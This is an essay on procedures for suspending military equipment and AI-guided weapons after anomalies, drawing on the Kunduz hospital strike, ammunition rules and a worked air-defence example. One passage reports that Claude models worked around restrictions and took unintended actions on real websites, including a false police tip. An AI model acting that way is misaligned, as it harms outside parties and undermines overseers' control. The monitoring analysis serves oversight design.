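At 2:07 a.m., less than a minute before the first shot, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters. Nobody there acknowledged them or plotted them on a map. If the crew had needed an acknowledgement before firing, the lack of one would have delayed the attack. The investigation later suggested requiring clearance through headquarters when time allows.

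### Nineteen minutes from the first call to the stop

The gunship fired 211 rounds. The two investigations give this sequence for the attack and its aftermath:

| Local time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2:08 a.m. | The gunship opens fire | U.S. Forces-Afghanistan |
| 2:19 | MSF's office in Kabul tells the American-led command that an airstrike has hit the hospital | Both |
| 2:25 or 2:33 | The special operations headquarters realises that the gunship is hitting the hospital; the report gives both times | U.S. Forces-Afghanistan |
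| 2:32 | MSF alerts a United Nations liaison and a Pentagon contact | MSF |
| 2:38 | The air controller tells the gunship to cease fire | U.S. Forces-Afghanistan |
| 2:56 | MSF texts the American-led command, insisting that the strikes stop | MSF |
| 3:13 | MSF tells the United Nations liaison that the firing has stopped | MSF |

After the first call, headquarters radioed the crew for the coordinates of their target. It then asked whether their fire had affected the trauma centre, which headquarters staff thought was a different building further south. The crew replied that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. They didn't know that this building was the trauma centre, so their answer wrongly suggested that the hospital was safe. Headquarters asked more questions but never ordered a ceasefire itself. It eventually contacted the ground commander, whose air controller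 passed the gunship the order to stop.

U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that it was at first unclear who was attacking the hospital because there was fighting all around the city. That reasonably explains why headquarters asked questions, but it could have asked them after stopping the gunship. A procedure could have required every aircraft firing nearby to stop at once after a credible report of fire on a hospital. Headquarters was already talking to the crew, so it could have given the order within a minute or two. The Afghan convoy was still about five kilometres from its target when the shooting began, so a pause would not have exposed it.

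An enemy could exploit such a rule by making false reports to interrupt an attack. Keeping the first pause short and checking the caller against known contacts would reduce that risk. MSF had given the military its coordinates days earlier, and its caller was easy to identify.

If an order had stopped the guns at 2:21, the attack would have lasted 13 minutes instead of 30. The published accounts do not establish when each victim died, so the number of people this would have saved cannot be determined. MSF staff recalled that the intensive care unit, where some patients were on ventilators, was the first room hit.

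The accounts also differ on how long the attack lasted. The American figure is 30 minutes and 8 seconds, while MSF estimated about an hour and some witnesses said an hour and a quarter. The American figure is probably closer for the gunfire, since investigators had the aircraft's recordings. MSF's log is good evidence that its staff believed the attack was continuing well after 2:38. Oxygen tanks and chemicals fed the fire, and further explosions may have sounded like more strikes, though this is conjecture.

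American investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its staff (MSF, 2016). Central Command said it had relied mainly on MSF for casualty figures and had not verified them independently.

### Discipline without a trial

The investigation found that the ground commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by authorising an offensive attack, and that he and the crew failed to comply with the law of war. It also found that the crew had not taken feasible precautions. The duty to take such precautions belongs to the same body of rules as the duty to suspend an attack.

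Sixteen service members, including a general, faced possible discipline. Campbell dealt with twelve of them, through measures that included suspension and removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining. Commanders in the United States handled five cases, including that of an officer whom Campbell had already removed from command. They issued reprimands or admonishments, set up boards to review the flight certification of three crew members, and required one person to requalify in their specialty. Nobody faced a court-martial, according to *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016).

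U.S. Central Command justified limiting the response to administrative measures by saying that the errors were unintentional and that there were mitigating factors such as equipment failures. It accepted that some personnel had broken the law of war but denied that this was a war crime, a term it said was "typically reserved for intentional acts".

The military's position has considerable merit. The recordings show a crew trying to work out which building to hit, and nothing in the findings suggests that anyone knew it was a hospital. The crew repeatedly asked for clarification, which they would have had little reason to do if they were indifferent to civilian deaths. The hospital had MSF flags on its roof but no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. The ground force had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. On this view, the people involved made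 serious and even unlawful mistakes, but they believed they were attacking the Taliban.

Critics objected that a war crime need not be intentional, and John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the opposite claim "flatly wrong" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2016). If recklessness is enough, meaning that a person knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, the sincere belief that the target was a Taliban building might not be a complete defence. The ground commander knew he could not see the building and was relying on Afghan reports, which his own guidance did not allow. He ordered its destruction without establishing whether civilians were inside. The sensor operator had told the crew, on a channel the pilot was monitoring, that they might have the wrong compound, and the crew had no urgent reason to fire.

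Even if recklessness is enough to convict, a prosecutor would have to prove what each person was thinking. If the description of the gate settled the crew's doubts, they were careless but may not have been reckless. The case against the ground commander is stronger, because investigators found his account of the decision "internally inconsistent, implausible" and contradicted by other evidence. However, the investigators mostly asked whether people's beliefs were reasonable, and an unreasonable belief can still be sincere. The finding that he wilfully broke the rules of engagement does not prove that he was reckless either, because he could have known that he lacked authority for the strike without suspecting that he was attacking civilians.

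MSF alleged more than recklessness. In an MSF statement, its general director, Christopher Stokes, said the view from inside the hospital was that the attack had "a purpose to kill and destroy". He added that the charity did not know why and had no view from the cockpit. The recordings are strong evidence against a deliberate attack on a hospital, but the military itself collected and interpreted that evidence. The Pentagon rejected calls for an independent investigation, and there was no trial, so no court examined the witnesses.

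A written suspension procedure would have made the crew's state of mind easier to judge. If a rule had required them to hold fire until someone explained the conflicting coordinates, firing anyway would have been evidence that they knowingly took a risk. It is less clear whether anyone was held accountable for the lack of such a rule. The investigation blamed several headquarters for having no working response to the communications failure, but the published documents do not show which failings each person was punished for.

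## How armed forces already suspend suspect ammunition, aircraft and unmanned boats

Armed forces already have written rules for suspending the use of equipment that behaves abnormally. If a mortar round explodes too early on an American training range, for example, the Army's ammunition rules specify who may order a stop and what to do with the rest of the batch. They contain every part of a standing suspension procedure, from the event that triggers a suspension to the decision to resume use. But the Army wrote them for ammunition that explodes when it should not, or fails to explode when it should, so they apply only partly to a weapon that chooses its own targets.

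### From one bad round to a suspended lot

The current edition of Army Regulation 75-1, the U.S. Army's *Malfunctions Involving Ammunition and Explosives Policy* (2023), covers how to investigate and report ammunition malfunctions and how to suspend or restrict ammunition because of them. A companion pamphlet, *Malfunctions Involving Ammunition and Explosives Procedures* (2023), gives guidance on investigations and report forms. Two older documents describe the steps in more detail: the U.S. Army's *DA PAM 700-16*, a 2017 guide to managing ammunition, and a training course based on an earlier edition of the regulation. Some offices have since been renamed, and some details may have changed too.

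The 2017 guide counts misfires, duds, hang fires (rounds that go off after a delay), premature explosions and "abnormal functioning" as malfunctions. These malfunctions can occur in training, storage, transport or tactical deployment. "Abnormal functioning" is close in meaning to "anomaly".

The U.S. Army's *Ammunition Supply Point Procedures* (2025), the rules of a depot in Texas, distinguish a malfunction from an accident, in which the ammunition worked properly but someone was hurt or property was damaged. The typical accident is a soldier putting a hand over the muzzle. Copying this distinction for autonomous weapons would cause trouble. If a drone mistook a truck for a tank in the snow, but flew properly and its warhead exploded properly, an officer could reasonably classify the result as an accident and leave the other drones in use. A procedure for such weapons has to list wrong target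 choices among its triggers for suspension, even when nothing is broken.

After a malfunction, the unit's commander or the senior person present must immediately stop firing the suspect ammunition and notify range control or its equivalent. That person then contacts an ammunition or safety specialist, reports everything known about the event, and secures the site so that nobody moves rounds, debris or packaging.

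The U.S. Army does not require anyone to find the cause of a malfunction before stopping use of the ammunition. Many suspect rounds turn out to be sound. Human error is "probably the most common cause of apparent ammunition malfunctions", according to the Army's training course lesson *Identification of Responsibilities*. The Army therefore accepts stoppages that will look unnecessary once investigators have finished.

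According to the lesson, the local ammunition officer next suspends the affected lot, a production batch with its own number, until the command responsible for that type of ammunition sends instructions. The officer and local specialists also gather data for a preliminary report. Under the 2017 guide, the most serious malfunctions must be reported by the fastest means available, while lesser ones are reported through a database.

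These reports warn everyone else who holds the same ammunition. After hang fires at Fort Jackson in South Carolina, the U.S. Army's *An eye on ammo* described how specialists at Joint Munitions Command look for patterns of malfunctions in particular lots. An official there said the wider ammunition community hears of a malfunction anywhere in the world within 24 to 48 hours. Armed forces would need a similar way to share reports of software anomalies.

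The system works only if soldiers know which lot each round came from. At the Texas depot, staff and the receiving unit check lot numbers together when they load the ammunition. Soldiers keep unused rounds in their original packaging and sort them by lot before returning them. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be a record of the software version, target data and mission settings on each machine.

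Investigators then look for the root cause. According to the training course, the ammunition command has 24 hours after the preliminary report to decide whether to send an Army investigation team. The U.S. Army's *Guided Missile and Rocket Malfunctions*, another lesson, requires the installation commander to preserve the site until the team finishes or decides not to come, and to keep all fragments for 90 days. If the malfunction injures someone, seriously damages a major weapon system or stops work for at least 72 hours, the Army's safety centre oversees an accident investigation.

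The unit that reported the problem cannot release the lot. The lot stays suspended until officials decide what to do with it, and they can make the suspension permanent.

Wider suspensions need more senior approval. The U.S. Army's *Responsibilities When the DAITM is Used*, also from the course, describes a "block" suspension, which covers every lot of one variant, and a "type" suspension, which covers every variant of a model. A "serious impact" suspension leaves less than half the stockpile serviceable, significantly affects the Army's readiness, or prevents a unit from meeting an operational commitment. The general in charge of Army Materiel Command can approve one if readiness is not affected. Otherwise, the Army's deputy chief of staff for logistics makes the final decision. The unit that saw the malfunction has already stopped firing by then, so the generals decide only how widely to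 suspend the ammunition and for how long.

All of this depends on soldiers sending in reports, and they are more likely to do so when reporting is easy. When the Marine Corps tried letting units email their reports, the quality, number and timeliness of the reports rose sharply within a few months, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Revised Class V(W) Malfunction and Defect Reporting*. Units could also attach photographs, which helped evaluators assess the problem faster. An operator who has to write a long technical account of every false label will probably report fewer of them.

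### Grounding an aircraft and stopping a firing range

A grounding order can take every aircraft of a type out of service at once. On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. A week later, Naval Air Systems Command, which is responsible for the type's airworthiness, grounded every Osprey in the American armed forces. Early evidence pointed to a failed part, but investigators did not yet know why it had failed.

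The command lifted the order in March 2024, after introducing new maintenance and flight procedures. It had decided that it understood the failure well enough to manage the risk, and did not wait for the Air Force to publish its accident report that August. At first, crews had to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield.

The command paused Osprey flights again in December 2024 after another gearbox problem. This time it sorted the aircraft by their gearboxes' flight hours and put tighter limits on those below a threshold. Much like a lot number, the flight hours separated the higher-risk aircraft from the rest.

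Firing ranges have the simplest procedure. An American machine-gun manual posted by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, requires whoever notices an unsafe condition to call a ceasefire at once. Firing resumes only when the officer in charge directs it. The West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief*, which covers a range at the US Military Academy, also lets anyone who sees an unsafe act call a ceasefire. When shooters hear the call, they take their fingers off the trigger, put their weapons on safe and wait for instructions.

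Under these rules, one person can stop the shooting, but only a particular person can restart it. A junior soldier therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone before the stop takes effect. Such a rule could have helped the sensor operator over Kunduz.

The rule is easy to apply on a range, however, because everyone can see the firing line and hear the call, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025), the regulation that governs their ranges, is only advisory for deployed units in combat. So although the rule is good evidence that soldiers can learn to stop on anyone's word, it gives little reason to think armies would accept this during a battle.

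### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

The US Navy's 2025 trials of autonomous boats off California show how hard it can be to stop machines with nobody aboard. In a July test, one boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report by Jeans. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, built the boats. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes video of the collision, in which the first boat is adrift and the second approaches at high speed.

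Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The captain was thrown into the water and rescued. The Reuters report, which Dawn also carried, drew on a dozen people familiar with the programme. TechCentral.ie's summary of it, *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), lists software faults, communication failures and human error among the causes.

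After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired the technology for the test, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The pause affected one supplier and was not an order to keep every similar boat in port. Because it was indefinite, it also left open what L3Harris would have to show before work resumed.

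The boats did not attack anything, so the trials provide evidence about control of unmanned machines but not about target recognition. They still suggest two requirements for a suspension procedure. First, a stop may have to cover everything moving nearby. The stalled boat was hit because another one kept going, and if the two used separate control systems, officials would have needed a way to halt both. Second, people near a suspended machine need to know that it cannot start again. Someone towing a boat can reasonably assume that its engine will stay off, but this is unsafe if software can still start it. Cutting power to the engine or weapon would protect people better than changing a setting on a screen.

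### Two civilian suspensions of a single function

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, describes six cases in April 2026 in which driverless taxis run by Waymo drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Roads and Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a recall of 4,000 vehicles. Waymo paused freeway driving in May while it updated the software, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported, and later resumed it. In November, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), California barred the cars from freeways after several entered another construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back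 traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the United States but kept its cars running on city streets. The later fault may have been different, but the recurrence suggests that installing an update is not enough to justify resuming. The company would also need to test the new version on closures unlike those that caused the original failures.

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal, but it suspended access even for evaluations with no known incident. It could still run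 tests that did not need the live internet. A suspension can be triggered only after somebody notices a problem, and this one came well after some of the incidents. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

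### Why a software version is harder to suspend than a lot

An ammunition officer can use the lot number to identify which rounds to set aside, and the unit can usually carry on with rounds from another lot. Every machine running a faulty software version shares the fault, so the version number doesn't narrow down which of them to suspend. California's order covered only that state, while Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide.

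Under the definitions in the Army's training course, withdrawing a program from most of a drone fleet would be a serious-impact suspension, because less than half the fleet would remain usable. The decision would go to a general or to Army headquarters, and other units might keep flying until it was made. A procedure for autonomous weapons therefore needs a temporary stop that a local commander can order for her own unit, and an immediate warning to other units with the same version. Keeping an earlier, tested version ready would also help, because a unit could switch to it much as it would replace suspended ammunition with rounds from another lot.

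A new software version can also reach connected machines much faster than trucks can exchange shells. But a unit that has lost its data link won't receive the update and may not receive the warning either, just as the gunship over Kunduz never received the hospital's location.

Testing is also harder. If 1% of the shells in a lot are defective, firing 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of at least one failure, and firing 120 gives a 70% chance. The Army's 2017 guide accepts confidence levels as low as 70% in some missile testing, where each shot is expensive. Sampling works here because the defect is in the shells, so a random sample is likely to include some of the bad ones.

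Testing a sample could easily miss the fault in the drone software that mistakes trucks for tanks in snow. Suppose the software mislabels 2% of trucks in clear weather and 30% in snow, and investigators test it on 300 trucks, only three of them in snow. They would see about seven errors, six in clear weather and one in snow. A 2% error rate across all 300 trucks would produce six, so they could easily conclude that the software was fine. They would find the fault only if they knew to test snow separately.

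The performance of physical weapons also depends somewhat on their surroundings. The Army test-fires missiles at extreme temperatures and ranges because signs of deterioration often appear there first. Engineers have a fairly short list of conditions to vary for a missile, but for image recognition the list could include weather, camouflage, damage, unusual paint and objects nobody thought to photograph.

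Unlike investigators of a fired shell, investigators of a software error can replay what happened if the weapon saved its sensor data. They can run the same images through the same version of the software repeatedly, then change one feature at a time. They can also run the images on another drone to see whether the fault lies in the shared software or in one machine's camera or settings. The ammunition rules protect fragments and packaging so that investigators can examine them. An AI procedure should likewise protect the sensor recordings, software and mission settings, and forbid updates to the weapon until someone has copied them.

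### When stopping costs lives

In peacetime, an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Even the long Osprey grounding, which disrupted training and operations, did not leave a base undefended against an attack in progress.

The calculation changes when an autonomous weapon is protecting people. In a made-up example, ten enemy drones attack a base each night. An automatic defence system stops eight, and every two drones that get through kill one person on average. The system then develops a fault that causes it to kill two friendly soldiers a night. Switching it off would prevent those two deaths but let eight more drones through, causing four. If a crew approving each shot could still stop six drones, only two more would get through, causing one extra death. Manual approval would then be the best choice, provided that the crew caught all the system's mistakes.

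## A worked suspension procedure for an AI-guided weapon

A hypothetical air-defence battery can show what a standing suspension procedure for an autonomous weapon would have to contain. The battery protects a town of 20,000 people and its power station from attack drones. It has a radar, a camera and a receiver for drones' radio signals, and fires small guided interceptors. In automatic mode, its software classifies each object in the sky and fires at those it identifies as hostile drones, while an operator and an assistant watch from a nearby shelter. In manual mode, the software still tracks and labels objects, but the operator must approve each shot.

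Hostile drones share the sky with the hospital's helicopter, a delivery company's drones, the army's own reconnaissance drones and large birds. An engagement counts as wrong if the target is not a hostile drone. In tests, 2% of engagements were wrong, and the commander accepted that rate.

### What published proposals contribute

Sehrawat (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon System and Command Responsibility*, makes a legal case for written procedures. He argues that standard operating procedures would tell personnel in advance which of a weapon's actions they may have to answer for, and would set a standard of care that commanders could be liable for failing to meet. He builds on earlier articles by the legal scholars Kastan and Press. His proposal takes up about a page and gives little guidance on what a procedure should contain, naming no triggers for suspension or conditions for resuming use.

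In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast or too far away for a person to intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive that tells doctors what to do once the patient can no longer decide. The commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers and engineers, then sign a document with nine kinds of content, including the terrain and weather the weapon can handle, the missions and limits the commander authorises, who may intervene, safety procedures, and records for later review.

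She warns that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illness rarely follows the course the patient planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement, and that commanders can restrict it to functions they are able to plan for. This is a good reason to keep the battery's permitted tasks narrow and to include a trigger for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

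Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose in *Law at the Speed of AI* to build the limits into the machine, using software or a dedicated chip to check each action against the commander's orders before the weapon carries it out. They have not yet tested the design. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe command in their chapter *Meaningful Human Command* as setting intent, rules and constraints in advance and then monitoring what happens. On that view, the commander should write the battery's procedure with engineers' help, because its thresholds express how much risk she accepts.

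### The commander's order

The order starts with six triggers. Its numbers are invented, and a real commander would take them from test results.

| Trigger | What stops | Who stops it | Condition for resuming | Who may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags a target, or the sensors disagree about it | That engagement | The software | The operator identifies the target from a source the software did not use | The operator |
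| The software selects a target outside the permitted area, hours or target types | Automatic mode | The software or any crew member | A technician finds the cause, and the software passes a replay test | Air-defence headquarters |
| Reviewers find four wrong engagements in 50 | Automatic mode | The reviewing officer | The software passes a replay test | Air-defence headquarters |
| Headquarters has not renewed permission for automatic mode within 15 minutes | Automatic mode | The software | The link works, and the crew has the current list of friendly flights | The operator |
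| A crew member sees behaviour they cannot explain | Automatic mode | Any crew member | The battery commander reviews the recording and finds an explanation | The battery commander |
| Anyone reports fire at a friendly drone or an aircraft with people aboard | All firing | Whoever receives the report | For manual mode, the crew confirms the positions of all known aircraft; for automatic mode, the software passes a replay test | The battery commander for manual mode; headquarters for automatic mode |

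The remaining rules cover what people do after a trigger:

1. If automatic mode stops, change to manual mode. If all firing stops, cut the power to the launchers and steer any interceptors in flight to the disused quarry. Keep the radar and camera running in either case.
2. Save the sensor recordings, software version, settings, alarms and approvals for the last 50 engagements. Record when someone ordered the stop and when the firing ended. Nobody may update the software until the copies are complete.
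3. Report the stop to air-defence headquarters by voice within two minutes. Headquarters warns neighbouring batteries, civilian air traffic control and every unit with the same software version, and decides within an hour whether those units must also leave automatic mode.
4. Software may narrow what the battery can do, but only a person may widen it again.
5. Nobody faces discipline for ordering a stop in good faith.
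6. During a mass attack, headquarters may restore automatic mode for ten minutes at a time, provided that a radar elsewhere confirms the attack and air traffic control confirms that no aircraft with people aboard is within range.

Several of these rules adapt published ideas. Blycha and colleagues would let learning software restrict an AI system further but never extend its authority. They would also log the order to stop and the actual stop as separate events, so that investigators can measure the delay. Devitt would have the weapon send its records to the commander as soon as a broken link is restored. The rule that anyone may stop the firing but only particular people may restart it follows the practice on firing ranges.

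Air traffic control is on the list of people to warn because of two events near the US–Mexico border, described in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026). In early February 2026, the Pentagon let US Customs and Border Protection use an anti-drone laser without notifying the Federal Aviation Administration, which then closed the airspace over El Paso for a few hours. On 26 February, the military used the laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection. Ding does not describe the laser as autonomous, but any battery can make the same mistake if its list of flights omits another agency's.

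### How the crew would notice an anomaly

Monitoring software can compare each new image with the data used to train the recognition software, and raise an alarm when the image looks unfamiliar. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, treats it as only one part of monitoring an autonomous system. The software has to catch gradual shifts as well as single odd inputs. A new model of drone might stand out in one image, but the change from summer to winter light would show up only across hundreds.

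Unfamiliar input can be a poor predictor of errors, though. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used 2,693 everyday photographs of people to test whether three standard detectors of unfamiliar input could predict when a recognition program would miss someone. The detectors scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The program missed people in ordinary pictures, which contained nothing unusual for the detectors to find.

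The researchers' own monitor scored 92.9%. It compares the recognition program's internal representation of a picture with that of a second, general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when they do not match. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the program found 84.5% of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the pictures. In rain, snow and fog, when a crew would need the monitor most, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor reduced the share of missed people by 57% in ordinary pictures but by 16% in bad weather.

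Those tests used photographs of people and looked for objects the program had missed. The battery's crew is more worried about the software mistaking birds and helicopters for drones, so the exact figures would not apply. The crew would probably still see a similar drop in bad weather, because the researchers had to set the threshold on ordinary pictures and keep it for the others, as a crew in the field would. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that running two models on each image takes extra time, and that an opponent could design images to fool both.

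The recognition software's confidence score cannot replace a monitor. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has detected an enemy truck, when fog is making it label every vehicle a truck.

Radio signals are a separate source of information. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports tests of a program that identifies drones by their transmissions and flags types it was not trained on. With 25 types, its accuracy was 95.12% when it had been trained on all of them and 96.08% when some were new. At 96% accuracy, the program still misjudges four signals in 100, and it cannot detect a drone that flies a stored route without transmitting.

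Even 96% accuracy means misjudging four signals in 100, and the receiver has no signal to analyse when a drone flies a stored route without transmitting.

Disagreement between sensors is useful when they fail for different reasons. If the radar and the camera each mistake 10% of birds for drones, both will be wrong about only 1% of birds if their errors are independent. If both mistake the same large, slow birds for drones, the figure could be close to 10%, and the sensors will agree while they are wrong. Blycha and colleagues make the same point about safeguards in general, and recommend separating them across different mechanisms, models and organisations. The operator therefore has to check a flagged target against something the software did not use, such as the flight list or a call to air traffic control.

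Breaches of mission limits are the easiest anomalies to detect. A simple program can check whether a target is inside the permitted area and below a certain speed, and fog does not affect the rule itself. But the program checks only the limits its author specified, so it would not flag the battery for shooting at a delivery drone that is inside the area, at a permitted hour, and flying at a plausible speed.

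People notice things that no rule covers, as the sensor operator over Kunduz did, but they may not speak up. Devitt suggests that people who supervise machines too fast for them to follow may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, because they fear being blamed. The promise not to discipline anyone for stopping the weapon in good faith is meant to reduce that fear, but a crew will believe it only after seeing a commander keep it.

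Review after an engagement is slow, but it is usually the only way to establish what the battery hit, and nobody can count wrong engagements without it. Soldiers collect the wreckage, watch the recording and ask other agencies whether they have lost a drone.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the battery's monitor sounds an alarm in 80% of wrong engagements and 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 engagements, 20 are wrong and 980 are right. The alarm sounds in 16 of the wrong ones and 49 of the right ones. About 25% of engagements with an alarm are therefore wrong (16 of 65 alarms), compared with about 0.4% of those without one (4 of 935).

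The alarm is informative, but three out of four alarms are false. If every alarm ended automatic mode, the battery would lose that mode about three times in every 50 engagements, usually because of a false alarm. An alarm therefore holds only a single shot.

If the crew never fired after an alarm, it would let 49 hostile drones through to spare 16 other objects. That is justified only if hitting a wrong target does at least three times as much harm as missing a hostile drone, which is plausible if the wrong target is a helicopter but clearly not if it is a goose. Asking the operator to identify the target takes a few seconds and often still lets the crew fire.

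The commander can also make the monitor more or less sensitive. The table compares the original setting with two invented alternatives, again for 1,000 engagements of which 20 are wrong.

| Alarm sounds in | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Right engagements delayed | Wrong engagements with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of wrong and 1% of right engagements | 20 | 51% | 10 | 10 |
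| 80% of wrong and 5% of right engagements | 65 | 25% | 49 | 4 |
| 95% of wrong and 20% of right engagements | 215 | 9% | 196 | 1 |

Moving from the middle setting to the most sensitive one catches three more wrong engagements but delays 147 more right ones. The crew would also learn that alarms are nearly always false. They might then start approving shots by habit, and could easily let the three extra wrong engagements through.

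Blycha and colleagues would record every approval against a named person. If a large number of requests came in at once, they would narrow the system's limits or require a second approver. They accept that the design cannot control how carefully someone considers a request. For an air-defence battery, narrower limits could be dangerous, because requests would peak during the heaviest attacks.

Running the monitor less often is a better remedy. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms if the monitor checked all 1,000 objects that pass on a busy night, but usually none if it checked only the ten that the software was about to engage. Under the order, a flagged shot also stays on hold until the operator releases it, so ignoring an alarm does not lead to a wrong engagement. A tired operator could still release a shot without looking, but the commander can at least measure the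 problem by adding recorded birds and helicopters to drills and counting how many the crew approves.

### How many errors should end automatic mode

The tests predicted one wrong engagement in 50. If there are more, the commander can judge the number by how often it would occur by chance, as with the mislabelled trucks. If errors are independent and the error rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* errors in 50 engagements is C(50, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*), where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* engagements out of 50.

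A rule could end automatic mode after four errors in 50 engagements. At the tested error rate of 2%, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three errors are 36.4%, 37.2%, 18.6% and 6.1%, which leaves about a 1.8% chance of four or more. If the error rate has risen to 10%, that chance is about 75%. The rule will therefore seldom stop a battery that is working normally, but it will miss a fivefold rise in errors about a quarter of the time.

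The last column below assumes that the battery fires at 50 targets a month and that reviewers start a new count each month.

| Errors in 50 that end automatic mode | Chance of stopping a healthy battery | Chance of catching a rise to 10% | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 97% | 4 months |
| 3 | 8% | 89% | 13 months |
| 4 | 1.8% | 75% | Nearly 5 years |
| 5 | 0.3% | 57% | 26 years |

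A threshold of three may be better for this town than four, even though four looks cautious. At a 10% error rate the battery makes about five wrong engagements a month instead of one, so each month without a stop adds four. A needless stop might mean three days in manual mode, which matters only if an attack too large for manual mode arrives in that time. If such attacks come once a month, the chance is about one in ten. If they come every night, a needless stop is much more harmful and four is easier to justify.

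Whichever number the commander picks, the count detects problems slowly. At a 10% error rate, the fourth error comes after 40 engagements on average, or more than three weeks. The rule also often misses smaller changes. If the error rate rose from 2% to 5%, the rule would be triggered only about 24% of the time, and the same holds if the true rate is 10% but reviewers recognise only half of the wrong engagements. Errors are also not always independent, since a single flock of geese could cause four in one evening and stop a battery whose software has not changed.

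Waiting for a set number of errors is also unsuitable for the worst mistakes, because the battery could repeat them before it is suspended. A single report that it has fired at an aircraft with people aboard, such as a helicopter, is therefore enough to suspend it.

### When an enemy wants the battery to stop

An enemy who learned how the triggers work could try to set them off. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes how outside interference forced a tactical autonomous vehicle into an emergency stop that looked like an ordinary fault, even though its other sensors still worked. A battery crew in the same position would not know whether to call a technician or prepare for an attack.

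The best protection against an enemy who provokes a stop is that most triggers end only automatic mode, so the battery can still fire with the operator's approval. How much this helps depends on the size of the attack. Suppose the operator needs ten seconds to check and approve each target, each drone spends a minute within range, and every interceptor hits. The operator can approve six shots in that minute, which is enough to stop four drones arriving together, but if 15 arrive, nine get through. An enemy would therefore gain almost nothing by provoking a stop just before a small attack, but a great deal by doing so before a large one.

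The exception for mass attacks narrows that gap. Over Kunduz, the ground commander's word alone was enough to invoke self-defence, whereas here headquarters needs confirmation from another radar and from air traffic control. But the exception does not help while the hospital helicopter is in the air. Headquarters would have to either endanger the people aboard or leave part of the town exposed, and the order gives no rule for choosing. Automatic mode also would not help if the fault made the software miss hostile drones.

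Some triggers are harder to exploit than others. An enemy cannot raise the count of wrong engagements by sending decoy drones, because reviewers class those as hostile, but a false radio call about a friendly aircraft could stop the whole battery from firing. The crew can return to manual mode once it has confirmed where the known aircraft are, which might take a minute or two. In the meantime, only a neighbouring battery with overlapping range could protect the town.

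Besides letting drones through while it lasts, a stop may also weaken deterrence. According to military officials cited by CBS News, a laser at the US–Mexico border shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by 75%. The drop may have had other causes, but if the laser did deter drone pilots, they could return once they heard it was out of use. This is another argument for staying in manual mode instead of shutting down.

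### When the link fails

A recall order works as a hardware stop, but only once the weapon receives it. To deal with lost contact, Blycha and colleagues limit the weapon's authority in advance, for example to an area, a period and a set of target types. While out of contact, the weapon checks each action against rules stored on board, and its authority lapses when it reaches one of the limits. This caps the harm a faulty weapon can do during an outage, but the weapon still can't be recalled until contact returns.

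The battery's cap is the 15-minute permission that headquarters has to keep renewing. In a heavy attack with two engagements a minute, a battery that lost its link just after a renewal could engage 30 more targets in automatic mode. At a 10% error rate, about three of those engagements would be wrong. A five-minute permission would reduce this to about one, but an enemy could then force the crew into manual mode by jamming the link for only five minutes. A commander has reason to choose the longer period when expecting jamming and the shorter one when protecting a town with a busy airport.

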